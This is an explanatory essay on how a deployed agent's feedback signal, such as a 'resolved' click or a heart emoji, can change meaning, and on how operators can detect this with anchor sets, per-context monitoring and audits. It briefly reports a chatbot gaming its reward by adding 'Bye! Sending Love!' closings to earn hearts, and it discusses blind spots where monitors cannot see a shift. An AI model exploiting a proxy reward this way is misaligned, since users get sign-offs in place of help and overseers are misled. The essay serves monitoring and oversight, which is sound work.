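# Detecting When a Deployed Agent's Reward or Feedback Signal Changes Meaning

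## What it means for a reward signal to change meaning

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent observes a situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy determines how likely it is to take each action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy so that actions that brought high reward become more frequent. In chess, designers can reward a win, but nobody can write down a formula for a good result when an agent answers customers' questions or picks videos. Designers of those agents use human feedback instead, such as ratings from paid annotators or users' clicks, likes and complaints. Because people can't rate everything an agent produces, developers often train a reward model on human judgements to score the agent's outputs, and use its scores as the reward.

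Most providers of large language models train on fixed data and release a new model every few months. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the code editor Cursor instead trains its Tab model repeatedly on users' responses to its suggestions. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing a key. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is positive exactly when p exceeds 25%. The model handled over 400 million requests a day in September 2025. Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a new version and collect the data for the next training step, so what programmers accept in the morning affects the suggestions they see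 that afternoon.

An agent with frozen parameters can also keep learning if it conditions on a record of past actions and rewards. Run and Ding (2026) survey such agents in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* and warn that an abrupt change in reward can make even a recent, highly rewarded episode a misleading example.

When designers choose the reward for any of these systems, they assume that high reward goes with the result they want. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) gives a typical justification. OneRec-V2 is a video recommender whose developers compared a reward model with live user feedback once the system was fully in service. They argue that user feedback reflects real preferences directly and so leaves less room for exploitation. In live tests, it raised watch time by 0.610%, against 0.537% for the reward model. But watch time is only a sign of satisfaction,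 and it could become a less reliable one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to an answer as a practical proxy, and do not claim to optimise satisfaction itself. They chose it partly because users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The researchers measured that relationship among Meta's users during one period, and it may not hold in later years.

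### Target, signal and context

For example, a company's support assistant might handle 10,000 chats a day and learn from a button marked "resolved". The company wants the customer's problem to be gone. This outcome is the target, Y. The assistant receives the signal, R, which is either a click or no click. The context, X, is the situation and the agent's behaviour in it, so it includes both the customer's question and the assistant's answer.

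The assistant solves the problem in 7,000 of the 10,000 chats. Users click "resolved" in 90% of the solved chats, because some people close the window without clicking, and in 10% of the unsolved ones, out of politeness or haste. That makes 6,300 plus 300, or 6,600 clicks, for a click rate of 66%. Of those 6,600 clicks, 6,300, or 95.5%, come from solved chats.

Here, the "meaning" of a signal is that last percentage within a given context, or P(Y | X, R), the probability of the target Y given the context X and the signal R. This definition doesn't depend on the button's label or what a user has in mind when pressing it. If 95 out of 100 clicks in some context go with a solved problem, then a click in that context means a 95% chance that the problem was solved.

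X includes the agent's behaviour, so a change in that behaviour is a change in context and need not change what the signal means. When the assistant learns to give better answers, a larger share of the clicked chats will be solved ones, but a click after a given answer to a given question may mean exactly what it did before. In practice, a log records context coarsely, perhaps as a topic and a language, and a change in anything it leaves out can look like a change of meaning.

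The example is close to commercial practice. Intercom, a customer-service software company, sells a support agent named Fin and charges $0.99 per resolution. Intercom counts a resolution when the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. A frustrated customer who leaves also counts, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the chat to a human. Fin's *Was that helpful?* (2025) reports that the company judges the agent by its resolution rate. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that Fin handled over two million conversations a week and that Intercom had trained the model behind it by reinforcement learning on real resolution outcomes. It did not report whether that training used the billing definition of a resolution. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026) describes the arrangement as a flywheel for training further models.

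### Composition change, meaning shift and changed target

Suppose half of the company's chats concern passwords, where the assistant solves 90%, and half concern billing, where it solves 50%. If billing grows to three quarters of all chats, the overall solve rate falls from 70% to 60%, the click rate falls from 66% to 58%, and the share of clicked chats that were solved falls from 95.5% to 93.1%. Yet the probability that a click means a solved problem is still 98.8% in password chats and 90% in billing chats. This is a composition change, in which the frequency of each context changes but the signal's meaning within each context stays the same.

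A composition change can still do harm. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses a case in which developers train a reward model on an early policy's outputs, then use it to score later policies whose outputs drift away from the early ones. The agent ends up operating in contexts where nobody has established what the scores mean. Periodically retraining the reward model, with the old examples reweighted to match the current policy, improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

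A meaning shift is a change over time in P(Y | X, R). Suppose the company redesigns its chat window, and the "resolved" button becomes the easiest way to close it. The same customers ask the same questions and get the same answers as before, but more of them click the button with their problem unsolved, so a click is now weaker evidence that the problem was solved.

Neither term covers the case in which people come to want something else. Suppose customers were content for years when the assistant explained how to change a delivery address, but now expect it to make the change for them. The company may run audits, which are costly checks of the target itself on a sample of chats and do not rely on clicks. An auditor who uses the old checklist will find nothing wrong, because the link between clicks and the old Y has not changed, even though the old Y no longer matches what customers want.

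How to respond to a changed target is partly a moral question. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes a person who gradually learns what they wanted all along from a person whose values change. If the person is only learning, there is still a fixed target to estimate, but if their values have changed, designers have to decide which values count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives an example in which Alice, to protect her health, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. If she later makes such a request, more data about her clicks will not settle whether the assistant should follow her earlier instruction or the new request.

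Researchers who study data streams have older names for two of these events. Concept drift is a change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. It is called virtual drift when only the inputs change, and real drift when the relation between input and outcome changes. If the signal counts as an input, a meaning shift is real drift and a composition change is a form of virtual drift. According to *What Changed?* (2026), real drift calls for retraining and virtual drift for reweighting the data or collecting more, and retraining in response to virtual drift wastes labels and can make a model's probabilities less accurate.

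### A shift that leaves the click rate alone

This example assumes that the assistant still solves 70% of chats after the redesign and, for simplicity, that all chats share one context. Under the new layout, users with an unsolved problem click "resolved" half the time. Among users with a solved problem, the click rate drops from 90% to 72.9% because some no longer see the button before they leave.

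| Per day | Before the redesign | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Solved chats | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Unsolved chats | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Clicks in solved chats | 90% × 7,000 = 6,300 | 72.9% × 7,000 = 5,103 |
| Clicks in unsolved chats | 10% × 3,000 = 300 | 50% × 3,000 = 1,500 |
| All clicks | 6,600 (66.0%) | 6,603 (66.0%) |
| Solved among clicked chats | 6,300 / 6,600 = 95.5% | 5,103 / 6,603 = 77.3% |
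| Solved among unclicked chats | 700 / 3,400 = 20.6% | 1,897 / 3,397 = 55.8% |

The shift goes unnoticed because the click rate combines solved and unsolved chats, which the log cannot separate. Solved chats lose 1,197 clicks and unsolved chats gain 1,200, so the total rises by three. If chats are independent, the daily total has a standard deviation of about 47 clicks, so nobody could detect a difference of three. The assistant's average reward is unchanged too. These numbers are contrived to cancel almost perfectly, which would rarely happen in a real redesign, but any mismatch that is small relative to the click rate's normal variation would go unnoticed just as easily.

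The redesign greatly changed what the assistant learns from clicks. Before it, solving a problem raised the chance of a click by 80 percentage points, from 10% to 90%. Now it raises the chance by 22.9 points, so the incentive to solve problems is less than a third as strong. The assistant is also rewarded for 1,500 failures a day, up from 300.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, give a simpler case with the same structure. At first an agent begins 70% of its runs on the left side of its world and 30% on the right, and the camera image is accurate. Later the shares swap and the camera mirrors the scene. The agent observes "left" with probability 0.7 both times, but "left" is always true before the change and always false after it. Once this agent moves, it can detect the change from the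 mirrored image of its movement. The support assistant can't do the same, because its next action brings another click whose meaning is just as uncertain.

Wibowo and colleagues would classify the redesign as reward-mechanism shift, a change in how rewards arise from the same state, action and next state. Their definition concerns how likely a reward is given what happened, which here is how often users click when the problem is solved. The company needs to know what a click means, which is how likely it is that the problem was solved given that the user clicked. By Bayes' rule, this is the click rate in solved chats times the share of chats that are solved, divided by the overall click rate, or 0.729 × 0.7 / 0.6603 = 77.3%. The company can read the overall click rate off a dashboard, but it needs to know which problems were solved to calculate the other two numbers.

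### Where the change comes from

An operator who finds that a signal has changed meaning has to look for the cause, because the repair depends on it.

The redesign is an example of the most mundane kind of cause, a change to the interface or the data pipeline. Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes* lists two versions of the resolution rate. The legacy version divides resolved conversations by all those in which Fin was active, and the updated one divides by those Fin had an opportunity to resolve. If some conversations offered no such opportunity, the same week gives a higher rate under the new definition. Keeping both versions lets a customer see that the increase came from the definition rather than the service. Reward models have pipelines too, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts rubrics, prompts, thresholds and normalisation schemes as parts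 of the reward function and recommends versioning them together with the model. A robot's interface may be a camera. *EvoHIL* (2026) deals with robots whose reward comes from a fixed visual model of success, and a change in how the scene looks can corrupt that model's output.

The user population may change. If the company expands into a country where people click "resolved" as a courtesy, the average click becomes weaker evidence that the problem was solved. This looks like a meaning shift unless the log records each user's country. If it does, the change is one of composition, because each country's clicks keep their meaning and only the mix of countries changes. Rare signals are especially sensitive to population changes because they come from a narrow range of uses. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot messages that Han and colleagues studied received a heart, and the hearts were concentrated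 in emotional companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

Rating standards can change while the users and what they want stay the same. For example, annotators may receive a stricter guideline, or customers who have grown used to good answers may stop clicking on adequate ones. A change in the target can cause the same drop in clicks but needs a very different fix. The company has to reassess what a click indicates if the standards changed, but rewrite the objective if the target did.

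The remaining cause is the agent's own behavior. When Han and colleagues put too much weight on predicted hearts, the model began to add repetitive closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave hearts to end a conversation warmly, and a policy trained to earn hearts can add a warm goodbye whether or not the conversation went well. No designer changed the interface and no new users arrived, so the release notes would not show the cause.

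### Three questions for the operator

The company first has to determine whether the meaning of the click has changed, which the click rate can't show. The rate fell by eight points in the bad month for invoices even though clicks still meant the same thing, and it stayed flat after the redesign even though the click had lost its earlier meaning. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that detecting real drift typically takes labelled data, which for the company means chats whose true outcome somebody has checked. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no statistic of the inputs alone can reveal the change if the distribution of the inputs stays the same.

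The assistant keeps learning while the company checks the signal. A ten-day delay after the redesign gives the assistant 12,000 more rewards for unsolved problems. So the company also has to work out how to limit the harm before it knows whether anything is wrong.

The last question is when neither detection nor a bound on harm can be guaranteed. If nobody ever checks whether problems were solved, and the meaning of clicks can change in any way and at any speed, the company can guarantee either one only by making a further assumption, and it needs to know what that assumption is.

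## Measuring how stable the feedback is before deployment

People change their judgements even when nothing important has changed. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie et al., 2025) found that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language-processing tasks, and that researchers in the field rarely report how often annotators agree with themselves. A company that treated every changed judgement as a warning would raise too many false alarms, so it first needs to know how much its raters' judgements normally vary. It should measure this before deployment, when the agent hasn't yet had a chance to affect the ratings.

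The support company can't collect each click twice, because customers won't come back to a closed chat to press the button again. Its audits depend on reviewers who read transcripts and mark each problem as solved or unsolved, and so would any reward model trained on their labels. If the reviewers become stricter, the audits will show a falling solve rate even if the assistant works as well as before.

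### Building an anchor set and rating it again

The company should start by recording everything apart from the chat itself that could affect a rating, including the exact wording of the rating instructions, the layout of the rating page, the filter that selects chats for review, and the version of any reward model. It should keep the same record for automated raters. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) compared two sessions in which language models rated metaphors. GPT-4o mini's ratings from the two sessions correlated at 0.98 or higher when collected through its programming interface, but at 0.66 to 0.91 when collected through the ChatGPT website. The company should also compare average scores, because two sets of ratings can correlate perfectly even if every score fell by the same amount.

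Next, the company needs an anchor set, a fixed set of cases that people rate again at intervals. It might pick 200 chats with the same mix of easy and hard problems as its real traffic. The reviewers rate them, then rate them again two weeks later without seeing their first answers. The share of chats on which a reviewer's two answers differ is the normal reversal rate. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes this test-retest method as the standard way to measure whether annotators agree with themselves, and notes that it takes time and money. Because the chats are identical both times, a composition change can't explain a difference in the ratings.

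A few of the items should have an obvious answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators judge how similar two chatbot responses were, and included some pairs of identical responses. Annotators gave these pairs the top score in all 16 judgements in the first round and in 15 of 16 in the second. Lower scores would have given the researchers reason to suspect inattention rather than a change of opinion.

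The company should also have new people rate the anchor set, because returning reviewers may have learned, grown tired or remembered their answers, but it should analyse the newcomers' ratings separately. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, while two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The average is 40% for all three and 27% for the returning pair, so pooling them would have made a change of staff look like a large shift in standards. It is fairer to compare this round's newcomers with those of earlier rounds. If new and returning reviewers both become stricter, the cause is probably shared, such as a revised guideline. If only the returning reviewers do, their experience is the more likely explanation.

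Reviewers should all work through the set during the same few days. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.98 for tweets that all annotators labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. The drop may have been caused by academic pressure on the annotators rather than the passage of time, because the labels were most spread out in the later batches, when that pressure was present.

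### How often people reverse themselves

People's preferences between chatbot responses can change within three days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of responses to their own ChatGPT queries, then repeated the comparisons three days later with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They were more consistent when they had first called one response much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%). With so few comparisons, the 68% has a standard error of more than 5 points, but the researchers dropped the slight preferences when training and testing their reward model because of this instability.

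*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) followed more people over more sessions. Participants saw pairs of hypothetical kidney patients and chose which patient should get the only available kidney. The results cover 404 people who gave valid answers in three to five sessions, on average about 45 hours apart. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features each time so that people wouldn't recognise the repeated pairs.

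Keswani and colleagues took each person's more frequent choice on each repeated pair as their usual answer and counted departures from it. People departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the patients' eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features conflicted. An anchor set therefore needs a realistic share of hard cases, because a company that uses only easy ones will underestimate the normal reversal rate.

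These percentages measure how often a person departs from their usual answer, while the company's reversal rate, which it gets by having each chat rated twice, measures how often two answers disagree. Suppose someone sees a pair ten times and picks patient A eight times and patient B twice. That person departs from their usual answer 20% of the time. But there are 45 ways to choose two of the ten answers, and in 16 of them, or 36%, the two answers disagree. If a company used 20% as its normal reversal rate, ordinary noise would set off alarms.

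### Separating a changed view from noise

A reversal may be a slip or a real change of mind. To tell these apart, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave each patient feature. They applied the models from two sessions to 10,000 random pairs of patients and measured how often the predicted choices matched beyond chance. If someone gives different answers to repeated pairs but the models from different sessions agree, the person is probably applying the same criteria with some randomness. The researchers put 55 people in this group. Another 153 were unstable on both measures, and their feature weights changed considerably between sessions. Since the researchers split the groups at the median, these counts don't show how common instability is.

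This separation is hard to make cleanly. Sixty answers are few for estimating eight weights, so random answers alone will make the fitted models differ from session to session. This may partly explain why the two measures of stability were strongly correlated, at 0.65. Even a real change in the weights can be ambiguous. Many participants relied on fewer features in later sessions, and Keswani and colleagues point out that they may have worked out what mattered to them or may have been tired. It isn't possible to tell which from the choices alone, so the company should ask reviewers to write down a reason when they rate an anchor chat.

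When annotators reverse a label, the new one is sometimes better. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, asked 25 annotators to mark which of 20 techniques of social influence appeared in a set of dialogues. Each annotator labelled 30 dialogues, spent two weeks on about 175 others, and then labelled the first 30 again from scratch. The total number of labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, yet on average annotators kept only 65% of the original labels for a technique. They used one label 46% more often and another 25% less often. Anyone who compared only the totals would have concluded that nothing had changed, just as the support company would from its steady click rate after the redesign.

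Markiewicz and colleagues think the annotators were learning. When they gave a language model 30 labelled dialogues as examples, it identified techniques slightly better with the later labels than with the earlier ones, scoring 0.536 against 0.521 on a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. This evidence is weak because the test labels came from the same annotators, who had attended a calibration session after the first round. The later examples may have matched the test labels better because they reflected the same habits. Still, the company would be wise to let its reviewers practise before it measures their normal reversal rate, or the baseline will include reversals that happened because they were still learning.

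### Rating an agent that is still learning

Raters who watch an agent learn may change their standards as its behaviour changes. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, claim that evaluators reward an agent for exploring early in training but later penalise the same behaviour because they expect the agent to head for the goal. Their data came from 50 people who scored agents in three simple games, for five or ten minutes per game. Ji and Chen used an image-recognition network to convert each short clip into an embedding (a list of numbers), then plotted the clips so that similar ones were close together. Neighbouring clips often had very different scores. Ji and Chen also showed pairs of clips that looked nearly identical but had very different scores, with the clips in each pair taken at least 100 time steps apart.

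This visual inspection can show that a person gave different scores to clips that look alike, but not that the person's criteria drifted, because the colours represent the scores and not when the person gave them. Lapses of attention would produce the same picture, as would differences that the clips don't capture, since three frames don't show where the agent had been before. To test for drift, the researchers could have shown people the same clip early and late in the session. Agents did learn better when the reward model compared only clips from the same five seconds than when it compared clips from the whole session, which offers some indirect support for drift. But clips from the same few seconds may also be easier to compare because they come from similar situations.

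*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports a more direct test. Online workers were asked to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. For the first two episodes, some workers saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, some saw an "alright" dog that avoided them by a detour, and some saw a good dog that took the best route. In the third episode, every dog took the detour, and the workers scored its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average score was 9.8 from workers who had seen the bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen the alright dog, and −10.8 from those who had seen the good one. Since all three groups scored the same step, the workers must have been judging it against what the dog had done before.

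MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as an advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the agent currently does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy might take in s, weighted by their probabilities.

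Suppose a customer wants to change a delivery address. The assistant can send a link to a help page (worth 0.5), explain the steps (worth 0.7), or make the change itself (worth 0.9). If reviewers score replies by their advantage, the scores depend on what the assistant usually does.

| Usual reply | Score for a link | Score for an explanation | Score for making the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a link | 0 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
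| Explains the steps | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Makes the change | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |

The best reply scores 0.4 while it is rare and 0 once it is routine, although it helps the customer just as much. The score for an explanation changes from positive to negative. An agent can learn from such scores if its designers expect them, and *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that one algorithm converges when it receives them. But an agent that treats each score as the fixed value of an action may unlearn a good behavior when the praise stops, and MacGlashan and colleagues report an example with a robot.

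The score for a given kind of reply would fall as the assistant improved, and a monitor tracking that score could wrongly flag the improvement as a change in meaning. Because ratings depend partly on the agent's recent behaviour, the company should log the policy version with every rating. Tracking the average score over all replies would be no better. If the scores are pure advantages, their average over the agent's own actions is always zero, however good the policy is, so a slow decline in quality would go unnoticed as reviewers got used to it.

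Asking reviewers to compare two replies to the same question avoids much of the problem, because V(s) is the same for both and cancels. In every row of the table, making the change scores 0.2 more than an explanation. However, the real workers didn't follow the formula exactly. An alright dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero, yet workers gave its first step an average of −18.3. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the agent's past behaviour, but weaker evidence that people compute anything like an advantage.

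### How many chats the anchor set needs

Suppose the reviewers normally reverse 15% of their judgements. The rate measured on an anchor set of n chats has a standard error of √(0.15 × 0.85 / n), which is about 2.5 percentage points for 200 chats. A one-sided 5% test, which gives a false alarm in one check out of 20, would flag a rate above 0.15 + 1.645 × 0.025, or about 19.2%. If the true rate rises to 20%, the measured rate will exceed this limit only about 62% of the time.

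To catch the rise 80% of the time, the company needs

n = [(1.645 × √(0.15 × 0.85) + 0.842 × √(0.20 × 0.80)) / 0.05]²

which is about 340 chats. The number 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection, and 0.05 is the size of the rise. This calculation covers a single check, and a company that checks every month needs a stricter threshold.

The formula also treats the 15% as known exactly. If the company estimates the normal rate from one round of ratings and compares it with a second, independent round of the same size, it needs about 710 chats in each. The formula also assumes that reversals are independent, which is false if some reviewers are more erratic than others. With ten reviewers who rate 34 chats each, and a modest correlation of 0.05 between reversals by the same reviewer, the 340 ratings provide only as much information as about 130 independent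 ones. It is therefore better to spread the chats across many reviewers.

The company can also use the same ratings to check the direction of the reversals. Suppose the reviewers reverse 30 of 200 judgements, the normal 15%, but 24 of the 30 go from "solved" to "unsolved". Noise alone should produce about equal numbers in each direction, and the chance of it producing 24 or more in this direction is about 1 in 1,400. The reviewers have almost certainly become stricter, even though the reversal rate is normal.

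### Where anchor sets fail

Reviewers who remember a chat may repeat their old answer to be consistent, which makes the normal reversal rate look too low and can hide a real change in standards. Shuffling the order of the anchor chats helps, as does mixing them into ordinary work so that reviewers don't know which ones they have seen before. The company can also reserve part of the set only for new reviewers.

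A harder problem is that old items don't cover new kinds of behaviour. If the assistant could only explain how to change an address when the company built its anchor set, none of the 200 chats will show it making the change itself. Reviewers could rate the old chats consistently and still disagree about whether a change that the customer never confirmed counts as a solved problem. The chatbot that learned to say "Bye! Sending Love!" is similar, because an anchor set from before its training would have contained few such goodbyes. The company has to add chats as new behaviours appear and measure their reversal rate separately, while keeping enough old chats to compare with earlier rounds.

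Even a complete anchor set with perfectly steady ratings would not have revealed the effect of redesigning the chat window. The reviewers read transcripts and never see the "resolved" button, so their ratings would have stayed the same while a click became weaker evidence of a solved problem. Steady ratings give the company reason to trust its reviewers, but it still needs them to rate fresh chats to find out how well a click now indicates that a problem was solved.

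## Choosing what to monitor

The support company could monitor six data streams. Some come free with every chat, while others arrive days later or cost money. No single stream reveals every kind of change.

| Stream | Changes it can reveal | Changes it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts, such as topic, language and policy version | A new mix of users or questions, or new behaviour by the assistant | Any change in how users click or in whether the answers work |
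| Average click rate | A large net change in clicking, from any cause | Changes that offset each other |
| Click rate within each context | A redesign or new clicking habits, separate from any change in the mix of questions | Offsetting changes within a context, and failures that users don't notice |
| Disagreement among reward models | Behaviour unlike the chats the models learned from | Errors that all the models share |
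| Later outcomes, such as reopened tickets | Failures that customers notice after they click | Failures that customers never report, and anything too recent |
| Audits of the target | A change in how well clicks indicate solved problems | A changed target, if auditors keep the old checklist |

### Reading the cheap streams

The easiest check is to compare this month's contexts with last month's. Many companies use the population stability index, which sums (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share) over all categories. If billing grows from half of all chats to three quarters, the index is 0.25 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 2, or about 0.27. A common rule of thumb is to raise an alarm above 0.2, so this shift would trigger one even though clicks in each topic mean exactly what they did before. The redesign of the chat window doesn't change the mix of topics, so the index stays at zero.

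Click rates within each topic are more informative. Suppose the chats are split evenly between passwords and billing, as in the earlier example, and the redesign changes clicking habits equally in both topics. The click rate falls from 82% to 70.6% in password chats and rises from 50% to 61.5% in billing chats. With 5,000 chats a day in each topic, both changes are more than 15 times the normal daily standard deviation, although the overall rate stays at 66%.

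From this, the company can tell that something has changed, but not what. If it assumed that users click as they always have, it would conclude that the assistant now solves 76% of password problems and 64% of billing problems, when the true rates are still 90% and 50%. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) points out that unlabelled data can reveal a change in outcomes if each outcome still produces the same pattern of inputs. That condition fails here because the redesign changed how often customers with solved problems click.

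Cobb and Van Looveren also recommend that operators specify which changes a detector should ignore. In one of their examples, a model identifies animals in photographs. At night it receives only night-time images, so a detector that compares them with a reference set from the whole day would raise an alarm every night. A better detector compares them with other night-time images, just as the company should compare billing chats with earlier billing chats.

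Disagreement among reward models can reveal contexts where nobody has established what the scores mean. The company could train several models on the same human judgements from different random starting points and track how much their scores differ. If the assistant begins to change delivery addresses itself, or learns a trick that raises its scores, the models may disagree because they weren't trained on such chats. But if the meaning of clicks changes, models trained on old clicks will all be wrong in the same way.

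Monitoring disagreement between models can also cause many false alarms. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) tested a method called Detectron in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. Detectron trains a second classifier to match the deployed model on old data and contradict it on new data. On the largest samples in their comparison, it caught 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. They explain that two classifiers can agree on all the old data and still differ on unfamiliar cases that the deployed model gets right.

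Reopened tickets come closer to the target, but to notice the effect of the redesign, the company has to count separately the ones from chats that customers marked as resolved. Suppose customers reopen 40% of unsolved chats and 5% of solved ones within a week, whether or not they marked them as resolved. A day's chats then lead to 1,550 reopened tickets both before and after the redesign, because the assistant solves as many problems as ever. But the number that had been marked as resolved rises from 435 to 855. The meaning of reopening can also change. If the company hides its contact form, fewer customers will reopen a ticket, even if just as many still have a problem.

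### Why contexts and signals are not enough

Some changes in a signal's meaning do not show up in any log of contexts and signals. A monitor might read n context-signal pairs, (X₁, R₁) to (Xₙ, Rₙ), compute a number T from them, and raise an alarm when T exceeds a threshold c.

1. Let A be the set of all possible logs for which T is above c. The company fixed the formula for T and the threshold in advance, so A is the same before and after the change.
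2. The chance of an alarm is the total probability of the logs in A.
3. If the pairs are independent, the probability of a log is P(X₁, R₁) × … × P(Xₙ, Rₙ). A change that leaves P(X, R) as it was therefore leaves the probability of every log as it was.
4. The total probability of the logs in A is then also the same, so

P(alarm after the change) = P(alarm with no change) = the false-alarm rate.

The argument does not use the target Y. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 1% chance of raising an alarm after such a change, so its alarms carry no information about the change. This is true even if T comes from a large neural network, combines a hundred other monitors, or uses a billion chats. It is also true if the monitor runs continuously, in which case A is the set of logs that trigger an alarm at any time. If the pairs depend on each other, the argument still holds as long as the change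 leaves the probability of each whole sequence the same.

The redesign comes close to this case if the company logs only clicks. The click rate moves from 66.00% to 66.03%, so a one-sided daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise an alarm on about 5.7% of days. Adding the topic to the log makes the redesign detectable, because P(X, R) then changes. But richer logs don't always help. Suppose the assistant can issue refunds, and an update to the payment system makes one refund in five silently fail to arrive. Customers ask the same questions, read the same confirmation and click "resolved" just as often, so P(X, R) stays the same even if X includes the full transcript. The assistant learns from the same X and R, so its behaviour wouldn't reveal the fault either.

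*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* shows that monitors that don't use true outcomes can miss a change in P(Y | X). The study used 1.37 million consumer loans from 2008 to 2018. It trained a simple model on the 2008 loans to predict defaults, then tracked the borrowers' features and the model's scores, uncertainty and confidence. To simulate a pure change in P(Y | X), the study flipped 3% of the default labels in the 2009 data, rising to 25% from 2013 onwards, and left the features unchanged. All four measures were identical to those from the original data in every year. Adding noise to the features changed the feature and score measures, but flipping labels as well made no further difference.

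These zeros were guaranteed because the monitors computed their results from data that the study hadn't altered. They confirm that the software works, but they are not independent evidence for the limit. More surprisingly, all four monitors exceeded their alarm thresholds every year from 2012 to 2018 even on the original data, because borrowers and lending standards had changed so much since 2008. A company that never updated its reference data would soon have a permanent alarm, which it couldn't use to detect new faults.

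*A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten detectors that use no labels and tests seven of them on eleven real data streams. The other three were too slow or depended on chance. According to the loan study, the benchmark confirms that these detectors can't find a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes unless the inputs change too.

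Condensing the data into a score makes even more changes undetectable. A conformal test martingale, for example, scores each new case, compares the score with earlier ones, and places a running bet that the cases are no longer interchangeable. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) proves that no such test can detect a change that leaves the score's distribution the same. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that this can happen even when the score is the best one possible given full knowledge of the data before the change. The average click rate similarly misses the redesign because it discards the topics that would have revealed it. The company should therefore keep several different summaries of its logs, but only information about the target can reveal the failed refunds.

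### Checking the signal against audits

Audits provide that information. To turn them into a stream, the company can treat each click as a prediction that the problem is solved, and each missing click as a prediction that it isn't. An audit then shows whether the prediction was right. Before the redesign, the predictions are wrong for 300 unsolved chats with a click and 700 solved chats without one, an error rate of 10%. After the redesign, those counts rise to 1,500 and 1,897, and the error rate rises to 34%.

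Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a monitor for such an error rate. It ignores changes in the data that do little harm and raises an alarm only if the error rate increases by more than a chosen tolerance, ε. The company first audits a sample of chats before deployment and calculates U₀, an upper confidence bound on the original error rate. After each new audit t, it calculates L_t, a lower confidence bound on the average error rate since deployment. It raises an alarm when

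L_t > U₀ + ε

The lower bound has to hold at all times simultaneously, because the company checks it again after every audit. An ordinary confidence bound is reliable only if it is checked once, at a sample size chosen in advance. In a simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas recalculated a bound with a 10% error rate as up to 1,000 observations came in, and the chance that it had been wrong at least once quickly rose above 10%. They use a confidence sequence instead, a series of bounds with a fixed probability, such as 97.5%, that all of them are correct.

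Suppose the average error rate never exceeds the original rate plus ε, so any alarm would be false. If both bounds are correct, L_t is at most the average error rate, and U₀ + ε is at least the original rate plus ε. L_t therefore can't exceed U₀ + ε, and there is no alarm. A false alarm requires at least one bound to be wrong. If the probability that U₀ is wrong is at most 2.5%, and the probability that any of the lower bounds is ever wrong is also at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This guarantee requires a bounded loss and independent audited cases, but it allows the data to keep drifting in any way.

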